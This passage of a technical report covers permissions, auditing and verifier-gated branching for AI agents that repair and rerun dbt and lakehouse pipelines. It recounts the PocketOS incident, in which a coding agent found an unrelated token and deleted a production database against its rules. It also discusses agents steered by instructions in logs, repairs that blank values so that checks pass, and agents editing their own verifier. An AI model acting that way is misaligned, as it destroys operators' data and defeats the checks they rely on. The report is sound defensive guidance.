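# Auditability and Compute Controls for AI Agents That Run Data Transformations and Production Jobs

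## How AI agents run transformations and jobs on a data platform

A data platform stores the tables an organisation analyses and includes the engines that query and change them. Some platforms are data warehouses, which are databases built for analysis. Others are lakehouses, which keep tables as files in cloud storage and let separate engines work on them. Until recently, people and fixed scripts did nearly all the work on these platforms. AI agents now do some of it, including writing queries, repairing broken code and starting the jobs that refresh a company's figures. How well anyone can review or limit that work depends largely on how an agent's requests reach the data.

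### Tables, pipelines and jobs

A table holds data in rows and columns, with one row per order, for example. A transformation is code that reads tables and writes new or changed ones, usually in Python or in SQL, the standard language for querying databases. Many data teams write their transformations with dbt, a tool from dbt Labs. Each transformation in dbt is typically a single SELECT statement (the SQL command that reads data), and dbt adds the commands that turn the result into a table. dbt Labs' *What exactly is dbt* calls such a transformation a "model", which is unrelated to language models.

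Transformations usually come in chains called pipelines, in which later tables depend on earlier ones. In this report's running example, a retailer's first transformation cleans the raw orders from the checkout system and puts them in a table named `orders_clean`. A second adds them up by day into `revenue_daily`, and a third arranges the totals into `finance_report`, which the finance department opens every morning. *Safe, Untrusted, "Proof-Carrying" AI Agents* (Tagliabue and Greco, 2025) defines a pipeline as a directed acyclic graph of transformations, meaning that arrows run from each table to the tables built from it and never circle back, so the graph determines the order in which the transformations run.

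An orchestrator is a program that starts production jobs at the right time and in the right order. A production job is a stored run whose results people or other systems rely on. In dbt, a production job can start on a schedule, after another job, or when another program requests it, and dbt Labs' *Jobs in the dbt platform* gives a maximum run time of 24 hours. dbt keeps some record of these jobs even when no agent is involved. dbt Labs' *Deploy jobs* describes a run history that includes what triggered each run, the exact version of the code, the timing, and the logs of every step. Users can also look up changes made to a job's settings in the past 90 days.

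The retailer's job runs at 02:00. One night it fails, because the checkout team has changed the column `order_total` from a number to text. `orders_clean` copies the column across without trouble. `revenue_daily` tries to add up text and stops with an error. By default dbt skips everything downstream of a failed transformation, according to dbt Labs' *Job commands*, so `finance_report` never runs. The platform now holds a fresh `orders_clean` next to two tables from the day before, and someone who opens `finance_report` may see nothing wrong with it. (Tagliabue and Greco avoid this half-finished state by running each job on a data branch, an isolated version of the tables. The retailer's job writes straight to production.)

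The engineer on call asks an AI agent to find the cause, fix it and rerun the job.

### Agents, tool calls and tool servers

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a task by choosing and making tool calls in a loop. This is close to the definition Hannah Moran of Anthropic gave at a workshop, "models using tools in a loop" (Willison, 2025). Anthropic distinguishes agents from workflows, where the model and its tools follow code paths that a developer wrote beforehand. The difference matters because a reviewer can read a workflow before it runs, but can only examine what an agent could do and, after the run, whatever record exists of what it did.

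A language model only produces text, so it cannot read or change a table directly. Instead, it makes a tool call, a structured request with a tool name and arguments that other software carries out. For example, a call might name the tool `execute_sql` and include a line of SQL that fetches twenty values of `order_total`. The tool server is the program that offers these tools to the agent and passes its calls to the data platform. Many tool servers follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard from Anthropic under which a server publishes a list of its tools, each with a name, a description and a schema for its arguments. The specification describes these tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model reads the list and chooses which tool to call.

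### One request, hop by hop

Suppose the agent needs to read that column. The engineer's question goes first to the application that runs the model, called the host in the Model Context Protocol (MCP). There the organisation can restrict which tool servers the agent may reach, require a person to approve a call before it goes out, and cap the number of steps or the time the agent may take. The engineer's words and the model's replies are best recorded at the host, because MCP is designed to keep the full conversation there and send servers only the context they need. An organisation that keeps only its tool server's logs will have a record of the calls but not of the request that led to them.

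The call then reaches the tool server. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) requires servers to validate inputs, control access and limit the rate of calls. It recommends that clients (the connecting parts of the host) ask for confirmation on sensitive operations, set timeouts and log tool use for audit. Developers are responsible for implementing these measures, and a careless developer can ship a server without them. Recording messages at this step takes little effort because MCP's Python toolkit traces every message by default. The server can also refuse calls. For example, dbt's `execute_sql` accepts one read-only SELECT statement and rejects anything else before it reaches the warehouse, according to dbt Labs' *dbt MCP FAQs and troubleshooting*.

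The server then forwards the query to the platform interface, in this case dbt Labs' hosted service in front of the warehouse, along with an access token, a user ID and a development environment ID. These identify the request, so the interface can check what that identity may do and record which account asked. The interface can also limit traffic. For the hosted version of the server, dbt Labs' *About dbt Model Context Protocol (MCP) server* gives a default limit of 5,000 requests a minute from one IP address. This protects the interface from overload but does very little to control the bill, since one heavy query can cost more than thousands of small lookups.

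The interface compiles the SQL and sends it to the query engine, normally under the engineer's own development credentials. The engine reads the data, and most of the warehouse cost arises at this step. It can stop a query that runs too long. It also writes the platform history, a record of queries, jobs and access that does not depend on what the agent reports. However, this history will show the engineer's account unless something else marks the query as the agent's.

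The request finally reaches the table, where permissions determine which accounts may read or write. These permissions matter even for a tool that only reads, because a SELECT can call functions and read from views, and the warehouse credentials determine what those can do. dbt Labs also advises against treating a switched-off tool as a security control, because the person who configures the client sets the switch and an administrator cannot enforce it. The company says that "Warehouse permissions are the control that holds." The result returns by the same route, the model reads it, and the loop repeats.

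A record made close to the engineer can include the reason for an action, but limits are much harder to get around when they are enforced close to the table. Neither is enough on its own for someone who later has to reconstruct what happened overnight.

### Finding, fixing and rerunning

The engineer asked for three things, and they need three different kinds of action.

To find the cause, the agent runs queries, which leave the tables unchanged but use compute and may expose private data to the model. To fix the fault, it changes transformation code. The change affects no data until something runs the code, and then it affects every run until someone changes the code again. To rerun the work, the agent triggers a stored job, which it can do without writing any SQL. It sends only a job number, but this call can have the largest effect of the three because the job rewrites production tables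 under its own production credentials.

The dbt MCP server can offer all of this. dbt Labs' *dbt MCP Server* lists 63 tools in nine groups for the release of 16 November 2026. Most only look up information, such as which tables exist, what depends on what, and how a run ended. The tools below take actions, or at least execute something. Their defaults are for the self-hosted version and come from dbt Labs' *MCP environment variables reference*.

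| Kind of action | Tools in the dbt MCP server | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Run a query | `execute_sql` | Off |
| | `show` | On |
| Change transformation code | `generate_staging_model` and two other code generators | Off |
| Build tables from the code | `run`, `build` | On |
| Trigger a stored job | `trigger_job_run`, `retry_job_run` | On |

Code generators write only boilerplate, so an agent repairing a transformation will more likely edit the file with its own tools and then call `run` or `build` to create tables from the edited code. The local configuration determines where those tables are created. dbt Labs' *Available tools* warns that this group of commands could modify warehouse objects and advises users to proceed only if they trust the client.

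The defaults are a little odd because the tool that accepts only a single SELECT is off by default, while the tools that start production jobs are on if the token has the right permissions. Because `show` also runs SQL against the database, an administrator who sees "SQL tools: disabled" might reasonably but wrongly conclude that the agent cannot run SQL. In a passage about data retention, dbt Labs describes the server as "a read-only access layer", which is fair as a description of what the server stores but wrong about what a call can trigger.

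`trigger_job_run` has options to override the job's code branch, its schema (the named group of tables it writes to) and other settings. Permission to run an approved job may therefore include permission to run it with different code, which the person granting it probably didn't intend.

### Why existing controls fit agents badly

Controls on data platforms developed around people and scripts. A script does the same thing every time, so one careful review covers many runs. People decide what to do as they go, but they work slowly and tend to hesitate before changing production. An agent also decides as it goes, but it works at roughly the speed of a script.

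Nobody can list an agent's actions in advance. When dbt Labs launched its MCP server in 2025, Ganz reported in *Introducing the dbt MCP Server* that the model sometimes made several unnecessary tool calls or made calls in the wrong order. Later that year, Tagliabue and Greco had agents repair a pipeline broken by a mismatch between software packages. Frontier models differed greatly in success rate, amount of text processed and number of tool calls. Models have improved a lot since then, but they still choose their calls at run time, so a company cannot know beforehand how many queries a repair will take.

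Under MCP, servers return a tool's errors in a form the model can use to correct itself and try again. This helps when the agent has misspelt a column name, but retrying is riskier when the tool writes data. *Troubleshoot and repair job failures*, from the lakehouse vendor Databricks, warns that a repair reruns each unsuccessful task from the beginning and can duplicate whatever the task had already written. If the retailer's `orders_clean` step adds each night's orders to the existing table, rerunning the whole job may count last night's orders twice. Rerunning only the failed part avoids that, but if the agent has put its fix in `orders_clean`, the fix will not take effect, because that step succeeded and will not run again. An experienced engineer might take ten minutes to decide which to rerun, while the agent may decide in seconds and choose differently on the next attempt.

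A script passes along the contents of a column without interpreting them, but an agent's language model reads error logs, table contents and tool descriptions in the same stream of text as its instructions. A customer's delivery note phrased as a command, whether by accident or on purpose, can therefore steer the agent. dbt Labs' *Debugging a failed dbt job with dbt Wizard*, a guide to the company's own agent, tells users to treat logs "as evidence, not instructions" and to review any command the agent derives from them. This advice is sound, but it assumes that a user is available to do the review. In an example from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, a job failure automatically starts an agent's investigation. If the job fails at 02:00, there may be no one to read an approval prompt.

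An agent can do harm within its permissions even when nothing has misled it. The quickest way to make the retailer's job succeed is to convert `order_total` back to a number and replace every value that will not convert with a blank. If the blanks include all the orders with a currency sign in the field, `revenue_daily` will be too low even though the job's status is "Success".

When the engineer wakes, the job has succeeded and `finance_report` has today's date on it. Somebody will eventually have to review what happened, perhaps an auditor months later who has never heard of `order_total`. The reviewer will need to know what permissions the agent had that night, rather than what it has now, and everything it did, including failed attempts and queries that turned up nothing useful. They will also need to know how much the warehouse compute and the model cost, and who is responsible for the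 result when the engineer typed one sentence and went back to bed.

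## Choosing the agent's identity and permissions

The retailer's platform allows or refuses each request according to the permissions of the account it is made under. Whoever sets up the agent's account therefore determines in advance most of what the agent can do wrong at 02:00.

To set up the agent's access, an administrator lists every tool the agent can reach, sorts the tools by effect, chooses the identity the agent will act under, grants that identity only the permissions the task needs, sets an expiry, and tests that forbidden calls fail. The order matters because someone who starts with the identity will probably pick an existing account, along with whatever permissions it has collected over the years.

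### Listing the tools and sorting them by effect

The list has to cover everything the agent can reach, which may be more than its tool server offers. An agent that can run shell commands can call any web service if it finds a password or token for it on the machine. The list should therefore include the command line, the files the agent can read, and the credentials in those files.

The list also goes out of date. dbt Labs warns that the tools on its hosted server can change without notice, and recommends that anyone who needs a fixed set pin a version of the self-hosted server. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, calls this problem tool-set drift. Drift can expand what an agent can do without anyone deploying new code, so the review recommends a new approval whenever someone adds a tool or changes an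 existing tool's schema.

Four groups are enough for most data work: tools that look up metadata, tools that read table contents, tools that change code or build tables outside production, and tools that change production. A tool's name is a poor guide to its group. `cancel_job_run` writes nothing, but cancelling the nightly run can leave `finance_report` a day old. `retry_job_run` rewrites production tables, though its name sounds harmless.

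Calls in riskier groups need more checking. Surapani and colleagues suggest narrow tokens and logging for low-risk reads, a server check for medium-risk operations, and fresh human approval for deletions, deployments and permission changes.

### A service identity or a delegated one

A service identity is an account that belongs to a program and has its own permissions. With a delegated identity, the agent acts with the permissions of the person who made the request. Databricks' *Authentication for AI agents* describes both for agents that run as apps on the company's platform. A developer can combine the two in one such agent.

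By default, Databricks runs the agent under a service identity, called a service principal, which it creates along with the app. Everyone who uses the agent gets the same access, so a repair doesn't depend on the permissions of whoever is on call, and an administrator can check one account to see everything the agent can access. However, the agent may have access that the user lacks, so an analyst who cannot open the customer table could ask the agent to read it. The platform history also records every request under the agent's account, so an auditor has to use the host's records to find out who made the request.

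The delegated form, which is in Public Preview, uses the user's own credentials. Databricks limits them to the scopes (kinds of access, such as sending SQL) that the developer selected and passes the reduced token to the agent with each request. Row filters and column masks then apply to the agent as they would to the user, and the audit trail records the user's name.

In *Governing AI agents at scale with Unity Catalog*, a Databricks article, Nasi and Leone prefer delegation because shared accounts with broad access make it hard to hold anyone accountable. They write that Databricks logs each action against both the user and the agent. By contrast, according to dbt Labs' *Connect apps with OAuth*, dbt records the user as the actor when a connected agent takes an action, just as if the user had worked in dbt directly. An auditor may therefore be unable to tell from the entry whether the user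 or the agent started the job.

Delegation can also give the agent far more access than it needs. The on-call engineer can probably drop tables, edit jobs and read customers' addresses, because the work occasionally requires it, and an agent acting as the engineer inherits all of these rights even if it only has to repair one column. Scopes remove some of these rights, but they are coarse. Surapani and colleagues point out that a scope such as `files.read` doesn't specify the purpose of the task, the relevant documents or any rule that access ends when the task does.

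Nobody is present on a scheduled run, so there is no user token to pass on. If the retailer lets a failed job start the agent, the agent needs its own service identity. Storing somebody's personal token instead would give the agent that person's rights around the clock. Databricks' *Manage identities, permissions, and privileges for Lakeflow Jobs* recommends service principals for all production jobs. A job that runs under a person's account may fail when that person leaves. It also requires that person to have write access to production data, which the retailer can revoke if the job runs under a service principal.

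For the retailer, a dedicated service identity seems the better choice, with the engineer's name recorded as the requester. However, dbt makes this a little awkward.

### Which tokens dbt accepts

dbt's hosted tool server accepts three kinds of credential, as dbt Labs' *Set up remote MCP* explains. One of them uses OAuth, a standard that lets an application act for a user without holding the user's password.

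| Credential | Permissions it carries | Can run `execute_sql` | Suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| OAuth sign-in | The user's, reduced to the scopes and projects the user approved | Yes | An engineer at the keyboard |
| Personal access token | All of its creator's | Yes | Clients that cannot use OAuth |
| Service token | Whatever an administrator assigned to it | No | Automation and shared set-ups |

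The server checks the caller's permissions on the project, environment, job or run that each call targets, so the agent may see a tool in its list but not be allowed to use it. Exploring the pipeline requires only read access to metadata. To run plain SQL, the caller needs read access to the project's Semantic Layer configuration (dbt's store of metric definitions), a development environment and warehouse credentials. If the SQL refers to other transformations through dbt's `ref()` function, the caller also needs permission to develop code. Starting a job requires write permission on runs.

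The third column is a problem for unattended agents. With a service token, an agent can rerun the retailer's job but cannot use `execute_sql` to look at `order_total`. Pasting the engineer's personal token into the configuration would solve this, but it would also let the agent do everything the engineer can do in dbt. It is safer to give the agent a separate warehouse account, with read access to a few tables, and a query tool that uses that account.

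The OAuth scopes have a similar problem. The scope `jobs:run` covers viewing, editing and re-triggering jobs, so a user cannot consent to a rerun without also consenting to edits. But scopes only filter permissions the user already has, so strict limits belong in the underlying permission set. dbt Labs' *Enterprise permissions* describes a set called Job runner, which can only run jobs and read their results. Job creator can also edit jobs, and Job admin can change environment variables and warehouse settings. If an account has several sets, the one with the most access applies, so adding Job runner to an account with broad permissions does not restrict it.

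An administrator can attach these sets to a service token and limit the token to chosen projects, according to dbt Labs' *Service account tokens*. But on the Starter plan, a service token can only query the Semantic Layer, so an agent that starts jobs would have to use a person's credentials.

Administrators can also restrict write access by type of environment, and dbt Labs' *About environment-level permissions* recommends restricting Production. The restriction covers everything in an environment or nothing. It can be applied to roles such as Developer and Analyst but not to Job runner, so a token that can start jobs in a project can apparently start the production jobs too. A retailer that wants to keep the agent from running certain jobs may have to move them to another project.

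### Granting the least that the repair needs

Least privilege, an old security principle, means giving each account only the permissions its task requires. Surapani and colleagues divide it into five levels for agents. An administrator can limit which tools are visible to the agent, whether the current step may use a given tool, which arguments the tool accepts, how much data comes back to the model, and what a sub-agent inherits from the agent that started it.

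The retailer can apply most of these without special software. The agent needs perhaps ten of dbt's 63 tools for the repair. Its warehouse account needs `SELECT` on the raw orders and the three tables built from them. Customer names and addresses can be masked because the fault is in a price column. The account also needs permission to use, but not manage, a small SQL warehouse (the compute that runs the queries).

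Even with narrow grants, an agent that reads several individually harmless tables can combine them into something nobody meant to disclose, a problem Surapani and colleagues consider largely unsolved. For example, order times and delivery areas together may reveal when a particular customer is away from home. Permissions on single tables cannot prevent this, so the practical answer is to give the agent access to fewer tables.

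### Starting a job with borrowed authority

The agent doesn't have permission to write to `finance_report`, but the nightly job does. If the agent is allowed to start the job, it can change the table indirectly, and the platform won't detect anything irregular.

In Databricks' example of this rule, user A creates a job and sets it to run as user B. When user C starts the job, it runs with B's permissions, so C may obtain data that C cannot read directly. Stored jobs are usually meant to work this way, so that people can run an approved operation without holding the permissions it requires. Security researchers call the harmful version a confused deputy, meaning a program with high privileges that uses them on behalf of someone who lacks them.

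Databricks makes the problem worse for agents in two ways. When a job runs a notebook (a document that mixes code and results), a person using the web interface needs access to the notebook to see the output, but a program using the API (the interface for software), as agents normally do, needs access only to the job. The job's "Run as" setting can also mislead, because a saved SQL query shared as "Run as owner" uses its owner's identity even inside a job that runs as a service principal.

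On Databricks, the agent should have the CAN MANAGE RUN permission, which lets it start and cancel runs. The next level up, CAN EDIT, would let the agent run any code with production rights by editing a job's tasks, even though it could not change the job's run-as identity.

dbt's `trigger_job_run` blurs this distinction, because its caller can override the job's git branch and schema. According to the documentation for Apache Airflow, an open-source orchestrator that can start dbt jobs, a caller can also override the job's steps, meaning the commands it runs.

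With the branch override, the retailer's agent could save its fix on a new branch and start the nightly job from there, so the production account would run code that nobody has reviewed. With the schema override, approved code writes to a different group of tables. This is useful for a trial run in a scratch schema, but it could also make a test job write to the finance department's tables if that job's account has permission. With the steps override, the job's stored definition has almost no bearing on what runs.

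dbt Labs' description of Job runner does not distinguish a plain run from a run with overrides, so the retailer should assume that the token permits both until a test shows otherwise. The surest restriction is to take `trigger_job_run` and its token away from the agent and offer a small tool that starts one particular job and accepts no arguments. The job's own account should have write access only to the schemas it normally fills, so that the warehouse rejects a redirected run. It also helps if the agent can save code only to a separate copy of the repository, because the job cannot run a branch that its own repository doesn't contain. The header that disables named tools on dbt's hosted server is no substitute, because the client sets it.

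### Why the platform has to enforce the limit

Surapani and colleagues argue that a prompt, such as an instruction to "never change production tables", cannot be an enforcement point. A model follows instructions with some probability, nobody can verify its behaviour against every hostile input, and a prompt leaves no record that anyone applied a rule. They value training that makes models propose fewer forbidden actions, but only as a first filter in front of independent controls.

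Controls on an agent's permissions can be placed beside the model, in the program that runs the agent, in a wrapper around each tool, at the tool server or gateway, at the operating system's boundary, or in the service that holds the data. Controls nearest the data are the hardest to bypass, but they often receive only a credential, which doesn't show who asked for the action or why. Controls at a tool server cover only the calls that pass through it.

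In April 2026, a coding agent bypassed all of the controls near the model and deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. The agent was built on the coding tool Cursor and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and Railway, a cloud host, stored the database. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the deletion to 24 April.

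The founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent was working on a routine task in the staging environment, a separate set-up for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume, and it looked for a token and found one in an unrelated file. By his account, PocketOS had created that token to add and remove custom web domains, the deletion took nine seconds, and the agent's rules forbade destructive commands. Crane also published what he calls the agent's confession, a list of the rules it had broken. The confession is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a model writes such a text afterwards, when someone asks for it.

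Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab confirms that the agent found a token on the user's machine and sent a single `volumeDelete` request, which the API carried out immediately. The token gave access to everything in the account.

According to Crane, Railway stored the volume's backups on the volume itself, so the same call deleted them, and the newest copy he could restore was three months old. Railway also kept disaster backups at another site, and it recovered the database. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduces Crane's 27 April post announcing the recovery. Railway's dashboard had always delayed deletions by 48 hours so that users could undo them, and the company has now extended the delay to the API.

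Crane says that every Railway token was effectively all-powerful. Abdelwahab replies that tokens could be limited to a workspace, a project or an environment, but concedes that the process of creating one did not make this choice obvious. They may both be partly right. A token limited to staging could not have deleted a production volume. But if the custom domains belonged to production, PocketOS needed a production token, and of the types Abdelwahab lists, only OAuth offers permissions narrower than a whole environment. Permission to manage only domains would have prevented the deletion.

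An isolated machine account that could not read the file containing the token would also have stopped the request, and was probably the cheapest measure available to PocketOS. Crane describes system prompts as "advisory, not enforcing". Neither the rules in the prompt nor an approval step in a tool server could have blocked the request, because the agent sent it straight to Railway's API.

### Policies that check each call

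Ordinary permissions cannot express a rule such as "may start this job, but only from the main branch". To enforce such a rule, the retailer needs a policy that checks each call's arguments before the call goes through. *Stop rogue AI*, Bilal's announcement of such a feature at Databricks, gives the example of a GitHub policy that blocks all file deletions and allows only approved engineers to merge.

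Databricks has a feature in Beta called service policies. A policy can be a SQL function that takes the caller's identity and the content of the request and returns allow, deny or ask. If it returns ask, Databricks pauses the tool call until a user approves it. One of the company's example policies uses this to hold writes when the caller is an agent rather than a person. An administrator can also have a language model judge each call against written criteria, but Databricks recommends a SQL function when the rule must give the same answer every time or depends on who is calling.

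The retailer's policy for `trigger_job_run` could allow the nightly job with no overrides, and allow a schema override if the target is the agent's scratch schema. It could require a person's approval for any other branch and deny everything else. The person needs enough information to judge the request, and a request made at 02:00 may have to wait until morning.

Argument checks work well on structured arguments, such as a job number or a branch name, but badly on free text. A rule that searches a query for the word `DROP` will miss a harmless-looking `SELECT` that calls a function with side effects, so table permissions are the better control for SQL. A policy that looks at one call at a time also misses dangerous sequences, such as reading a sensitive table and then sending an email. Policies also offer little protection if the agent can change them. On Databricks, anyone with the MANAGE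 permission on a tool server can attach policies to it, so the agent's account must not have that permission.

### Setting an expiry and testing the refusals

Permissions tend to outlive the task that justified them. Surapani and colleagues call this authorization decay. Token expiry only partly prevents it, because a token may still be valid after the task ends. In an example configuration from Microsoft for connecting an outside client to Databricks, the access token lasts 60 minutes and the refresh token, which is used to obtain new access tokens, lasts seven days.

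dbt's OAuth sessions also end after seven days, but only after seven days without activity. An agent that runs every night will never reach that limit. The user can switch off automatic renewal when giving consent, and that is the right setting for a one-off repair. To end a session early, the user has to disconnect dbt in the agent's client, because dbt Labs has yet to add revocation on its own side.

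It is better for access to end with an event, such as the completion of the repair. Surapani and colleagues favour issuing rights only when an action needs them. They also recommend suspending or retiring an old identity instead of deleting it, so that auditors can still see its history. Databricks checks some permissions during a run, so withdrawing them before the run finishes can make the job fail and leave the tables partly updated.

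The last step is to try everything the agent must not do. The tester should use the agent's own credentials in a script, with no model involved, because a model might refuse to drop a table even if its account has permission to do so. The script might try to read the payroll table, delete a dummy table in production, start the job from another branch and use an expired token. Each attempt should end in an error from the platform.

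Databricks documents that if a user's token does not reach an agent with delegated access, the standard helper function falls back to the app's service principal without raising an error. The agent then works with the wrong permissions, but its answers look normal, so only a test will reveal the failure. Databricks suggests a temporary tool called `whoami`, which returns a username when delegation works and a long identifier when it has failed. A second user should repeat the test to confirm that each request carries its own identity.

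### When the agent needs access nobody foresaw

A fixed set of permissions will sometimes be too narrow. A failure may originate in a table that no one thought to include, and an administrator who gets several requests a week for more access will be tempted to grant access to everything.

In 2025 Meta described a system in which agents help people request and grant access to its data warehouse. An agent on the user's side can suggest a less restricted table, arrange a limited look at the data, or write a permission request. An agent on the owner's side follows the owner's written procedures to handle requests and can propose access rules. Meta kept a person in the loop for permission requests, though it expected the agents to become more autonomous.

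Its most developed feature is a partial preview for people who are still exploring. The user's agent infers why someone wants the data from recent activity, such as tasks, documents and code changes. In Meta's example, which suits the retailer well, an engineer wakes at midnight to deal with a failed pipeline, so requests for data shortly afterwards are probably part of the repair. The owner's agent then examines the query and the tables involved, makes a decision and gives its reasons.

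Several safeguards in Meta's system do not depend on the model's judgement. Each employee has a daily budget for data access, based on their normal use. The system analyses the form of each query, such as whether it returns totals or a random sample. Fixed risk rules check the agent's decision before it takes effect, in case the agent malfunctions or someone attacks it. Meta stores the decisions and the steps behind them, lets data owners review them, and tests the system every day against historical requests.

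The division of labour is sensible because a language model is good at working out what a request is for, and the fixed rules limit the damage when it is wrong. Meta gives no accuracy figures, so it is hard to say how often the rules were needed. The design mainly served employees making requests for themselves, and Meta listed agents acting on people's behalf as future work.

### Permissions for the retailer's agent

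The table assumes an Enterprise dbt plan and an agent that may start without anyone present.

| Action | Identity | Permission | Enforced by | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the pipeline and read job errors | dbt service token | Metadata and Job viewer, one project | dbt | Replace every 90 days |
| Query order data | Agent's own warehouse account | `SELECT` on raw orders and three tables, customer details masked | Warehouse | End of repair |
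| Edit transformation code | Agent's own account at the code host | Write to a separate copy of the repository and propose changes | Code host | End of repair |
| Build trial tables | Agent's own warehouse account | Create and write in one scratch schema | Warehouse | End of repair |
| Rerun the nightly job | Job's service identity, through a tool that holds a Job runner token | Start one job, with no overrides | That tool, backed by the job account's own limits | Replace token every 90 days |
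| Write to production tables directly | None | None | Warehouse | – |
| Edit jobs, policies or permissions | None | None | dbt and warehouse | – |
| Read other people's credentials | None | Isolated machine account with no access to their files | Operating system | – |

The 90-day period is a judgement, and a cautious retailer might choose 30 days. The rerun row is the weakest because only the small tool blocks an override, and its token has to be stored where the agent cannot read it.

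With these permissions, the agent cannot finish the repair by itself. It can find the fault, write a fix and test it in the scratch schema, but the nightly job will keep running the old code until the fix reaches the main branch. If that takes until nine in the morning, the finance department will open a day-old report.

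## Testing and approving changes before they reach production

A day-old report is still internally consistent, but the tables across the platform no longer match each other. An analyst who combines the new `orders_clean` with yesterday's `revenue_daily` or `finance_report` will get mismatched figures and no error message.

### Why safe tables do not make a safe pipeline

Modern table formats make a write to one table atomic, so readers see either the whole change or none of it. In Delta Lake, one of the formats Databricks supports, each table traditionally keeps its own log and detects conflicts by itself, according to Databricks' *Catalog-managed commits*. The write to `orders_clean` finished and the table is complete, but the storage holds no record that three tables were supposed to change together.

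*Building a Correct-by-Design Lakehouse* (Sheng, Montana and colleagues, 2026) describes the same failure in a pipeline whose second run updates one table and then breaks. On most platforms, there is no way to detect from a dashboard that it is reading from an incorrect state. Data teams have tolerated this for years, partly because an engineer who breaks a pipeline usually notices and cleans up. An agent may start several trial runs in the time an engineer needs for one, and every run that stops partway in production can leave another mix of updated and outdated tables.

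### A transactional run

Bauplan, a lakehouse from the company Bauplan Labs, avoids the mixture by giving every run its own data branch. Sheng and colleagues set out the protocol, which would work like this for the retailer's nightly job:

1. Bauplan creates a temporary branch from production, with the same tables in it.
2. The job writes its new `orders_clean`, `revenue_daily` and `finance_report` to the branch, while everyone else keeps reading yesterday's tables.
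3. The verifier tests the tables on the branch.
4. If neither the code nor the verifier raises an error, Bauplan merges all the new tables into production in one atomic operation and deletes the branch. Otherwise production stays as it was, and the branch remains for inspection.

On the night of the failure, the job would have stopped in step 2. The finance department would still have opened a day-old report, but all three tables would have been consistent. The engineer could have queried the failed branch and found the text in `order_total`.

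The branch also makes the rerun simpler. If the failed run changed nothing in production, the agent can rerun the whole job from a fresh branch without counting last night's orders twice.

This workflow is practical because a branch doesn't need a full copy of the data. Bauplan uses copy-on-write, so a new branch is only a pointer to existing versions of the tables. Files in storage never change. When the job rewrites `orders_clean`, the platform writes new files for the branch, and a merge then points production at those files without copying them. Sheng and colleagues concede that the protocol adds some coordination work. This hardly matters for a nightly job, but it could slow a system that makes very frequent small updates.

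An agent's repair should not go straight to production, even after a successful run. The agent can run it on a review branch instead, and if the agent's account lacks permission to merge into production, a person has to do the final merge, as Tagliabue and Greco suggest. Production may have changed in the meantime, so it is worth running the verifier again just before that merge.

### What the verifier tests

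In Tagliabue and Greco's design, a verifier is a function that takes a branch and returns true or false. They adapt the idea from proof-carrying code, a 1990s technique in which the supplier of a program includes evidence that it is safe, and whoever runs the program checks that evidence instead of trusting the supplier. In their version, the data owner sets conditions that the agent's tables must meet. The comparison slightly overstates the guarantee, since a data verifier mostly tests business expectations and proves nothing mathematically.

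The retailer's verifier might require that `orders_clean` has one row for every raw order, that `order_total` is blank only where the raw value is blank, and that `revenue_daily` equals the sum of the orders it is computed from. The condition on blanks would stop the quick repair that blanks any value that won't convert. A looser condition, such as "revenue within 20% of last week", would catch that repair only if enough orders contained a currency sign.

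Some of these conditions can be written into the pipeline's code as contracts. In Sheng and colleagues' system, each transformation declares its columns, their types and whether they may contain blanks. Bauplan checks these declarations on the author's machine where possible, again when it plans the run, and again after the computation, before it saves anything. If `order_total` had been declared as a number that is never blank, the retailer's job would have failed at `orders_clean`, where the fault entered, instead of one table later.

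An agent that can edit the verifier or the contracts can make any output pass. The verifier should therefore be stored where the agent's account cannot write, and any change to a contract should be a separate request that a person approves. Even an unaltered verifier will sometimes pass incorrect tables.

### The evidence from Bauplan

In Tagliabue and Greco's repair test, the mismatched packages were two Python libraries, NumPy 2.0 for numerical work and pandas 2.0 for tables. The agent had tools to read logs, query tables, create branches and start runs. In a sample run, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 used all of them. It found the failed job's logs, changed the pipeline's declared software environment, and reran the pipeline on a debug branch. A verifier outside the agent's loop then decided whether the result could merge.

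Some models, including GPT-5-mini, failed at the repair, but their failures did not disrupt the lakehouse. This is probably the most useful result, because the design has to work even when the agent performs badly. However, Tagliabue and Greco show only that the idea is feasible. They did not run a full benchmark, and they give no success rates. A package mismatch repair is also easy to verify, since the pipeline either runs or crashes. The retailer's fault is harder because a wrong repair also runs without crashing.

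*Trustworthy AI in the Agentic Lakehouse* (Tagliabue, Bianchi and Greco, 2026) uses the same kind of repair in a wider argument. It argues that infrastructure is the main obstacle to using agents on production data, and that a platform that keeps many simultaneous agents from interfering with one another will also be easier to govern. In its version of the repair, an engineer writes the prompt and the verifier, the verifier makes a first check, and the engineer confirms the merge. This position paper adds no measurements. Sheng and colleagues report that people and coding assistants have created millions of branches on Bauplan, which suggests that branching works at scale but doesn't show how often a bad merge got through.

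Most of this comes from the vendor, Bauplan Labs. The company employs both of the 2025 demonstration's authors, two of the position paper's three authors, and three of the six on Sheng and colleagues' paper.

### When someone builds on a failed branch

Sheng and colleagues checked their own protocol for flaws by describing its commits, branches and runs in Alloy, a tool that searches small models of a system for cases that break a rule. The search found one such case.

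In the retailer example, the nightly job fails after writing `orders_clean` and leaves its branch behind. An agent then creates a new branch from the failed one for a different task and completes that task. When the agent merges its branch into production, the merge includes the new `orders_clean` from the failed job. Production now holds the mixture that the protocol was supposed to prevent, even though the protocol allows every step.

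Hiding failed branches, as the Postgres database hides aborted transactions, may solve this, but then nobody can reuse the work on them. If the branch stays visible, Bauplan could reuse an `orders_clean` table that took three hours to build when only `revenue_daily` has a bug. Hiding the branch completely would also prevent the engineer from inspecting it.

A compromise might be to let people read a failed branch but refuse merges from any branch that descends from it, unless a run has rebuilt everything downstream. The retailer can also have the verifier test all three tables, including those the agent didn't touch, before every merge. The rule that `revenue_daily` must equal the sum of its orders would catch this case.

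### Approximating a branch on an ordinary warehouse

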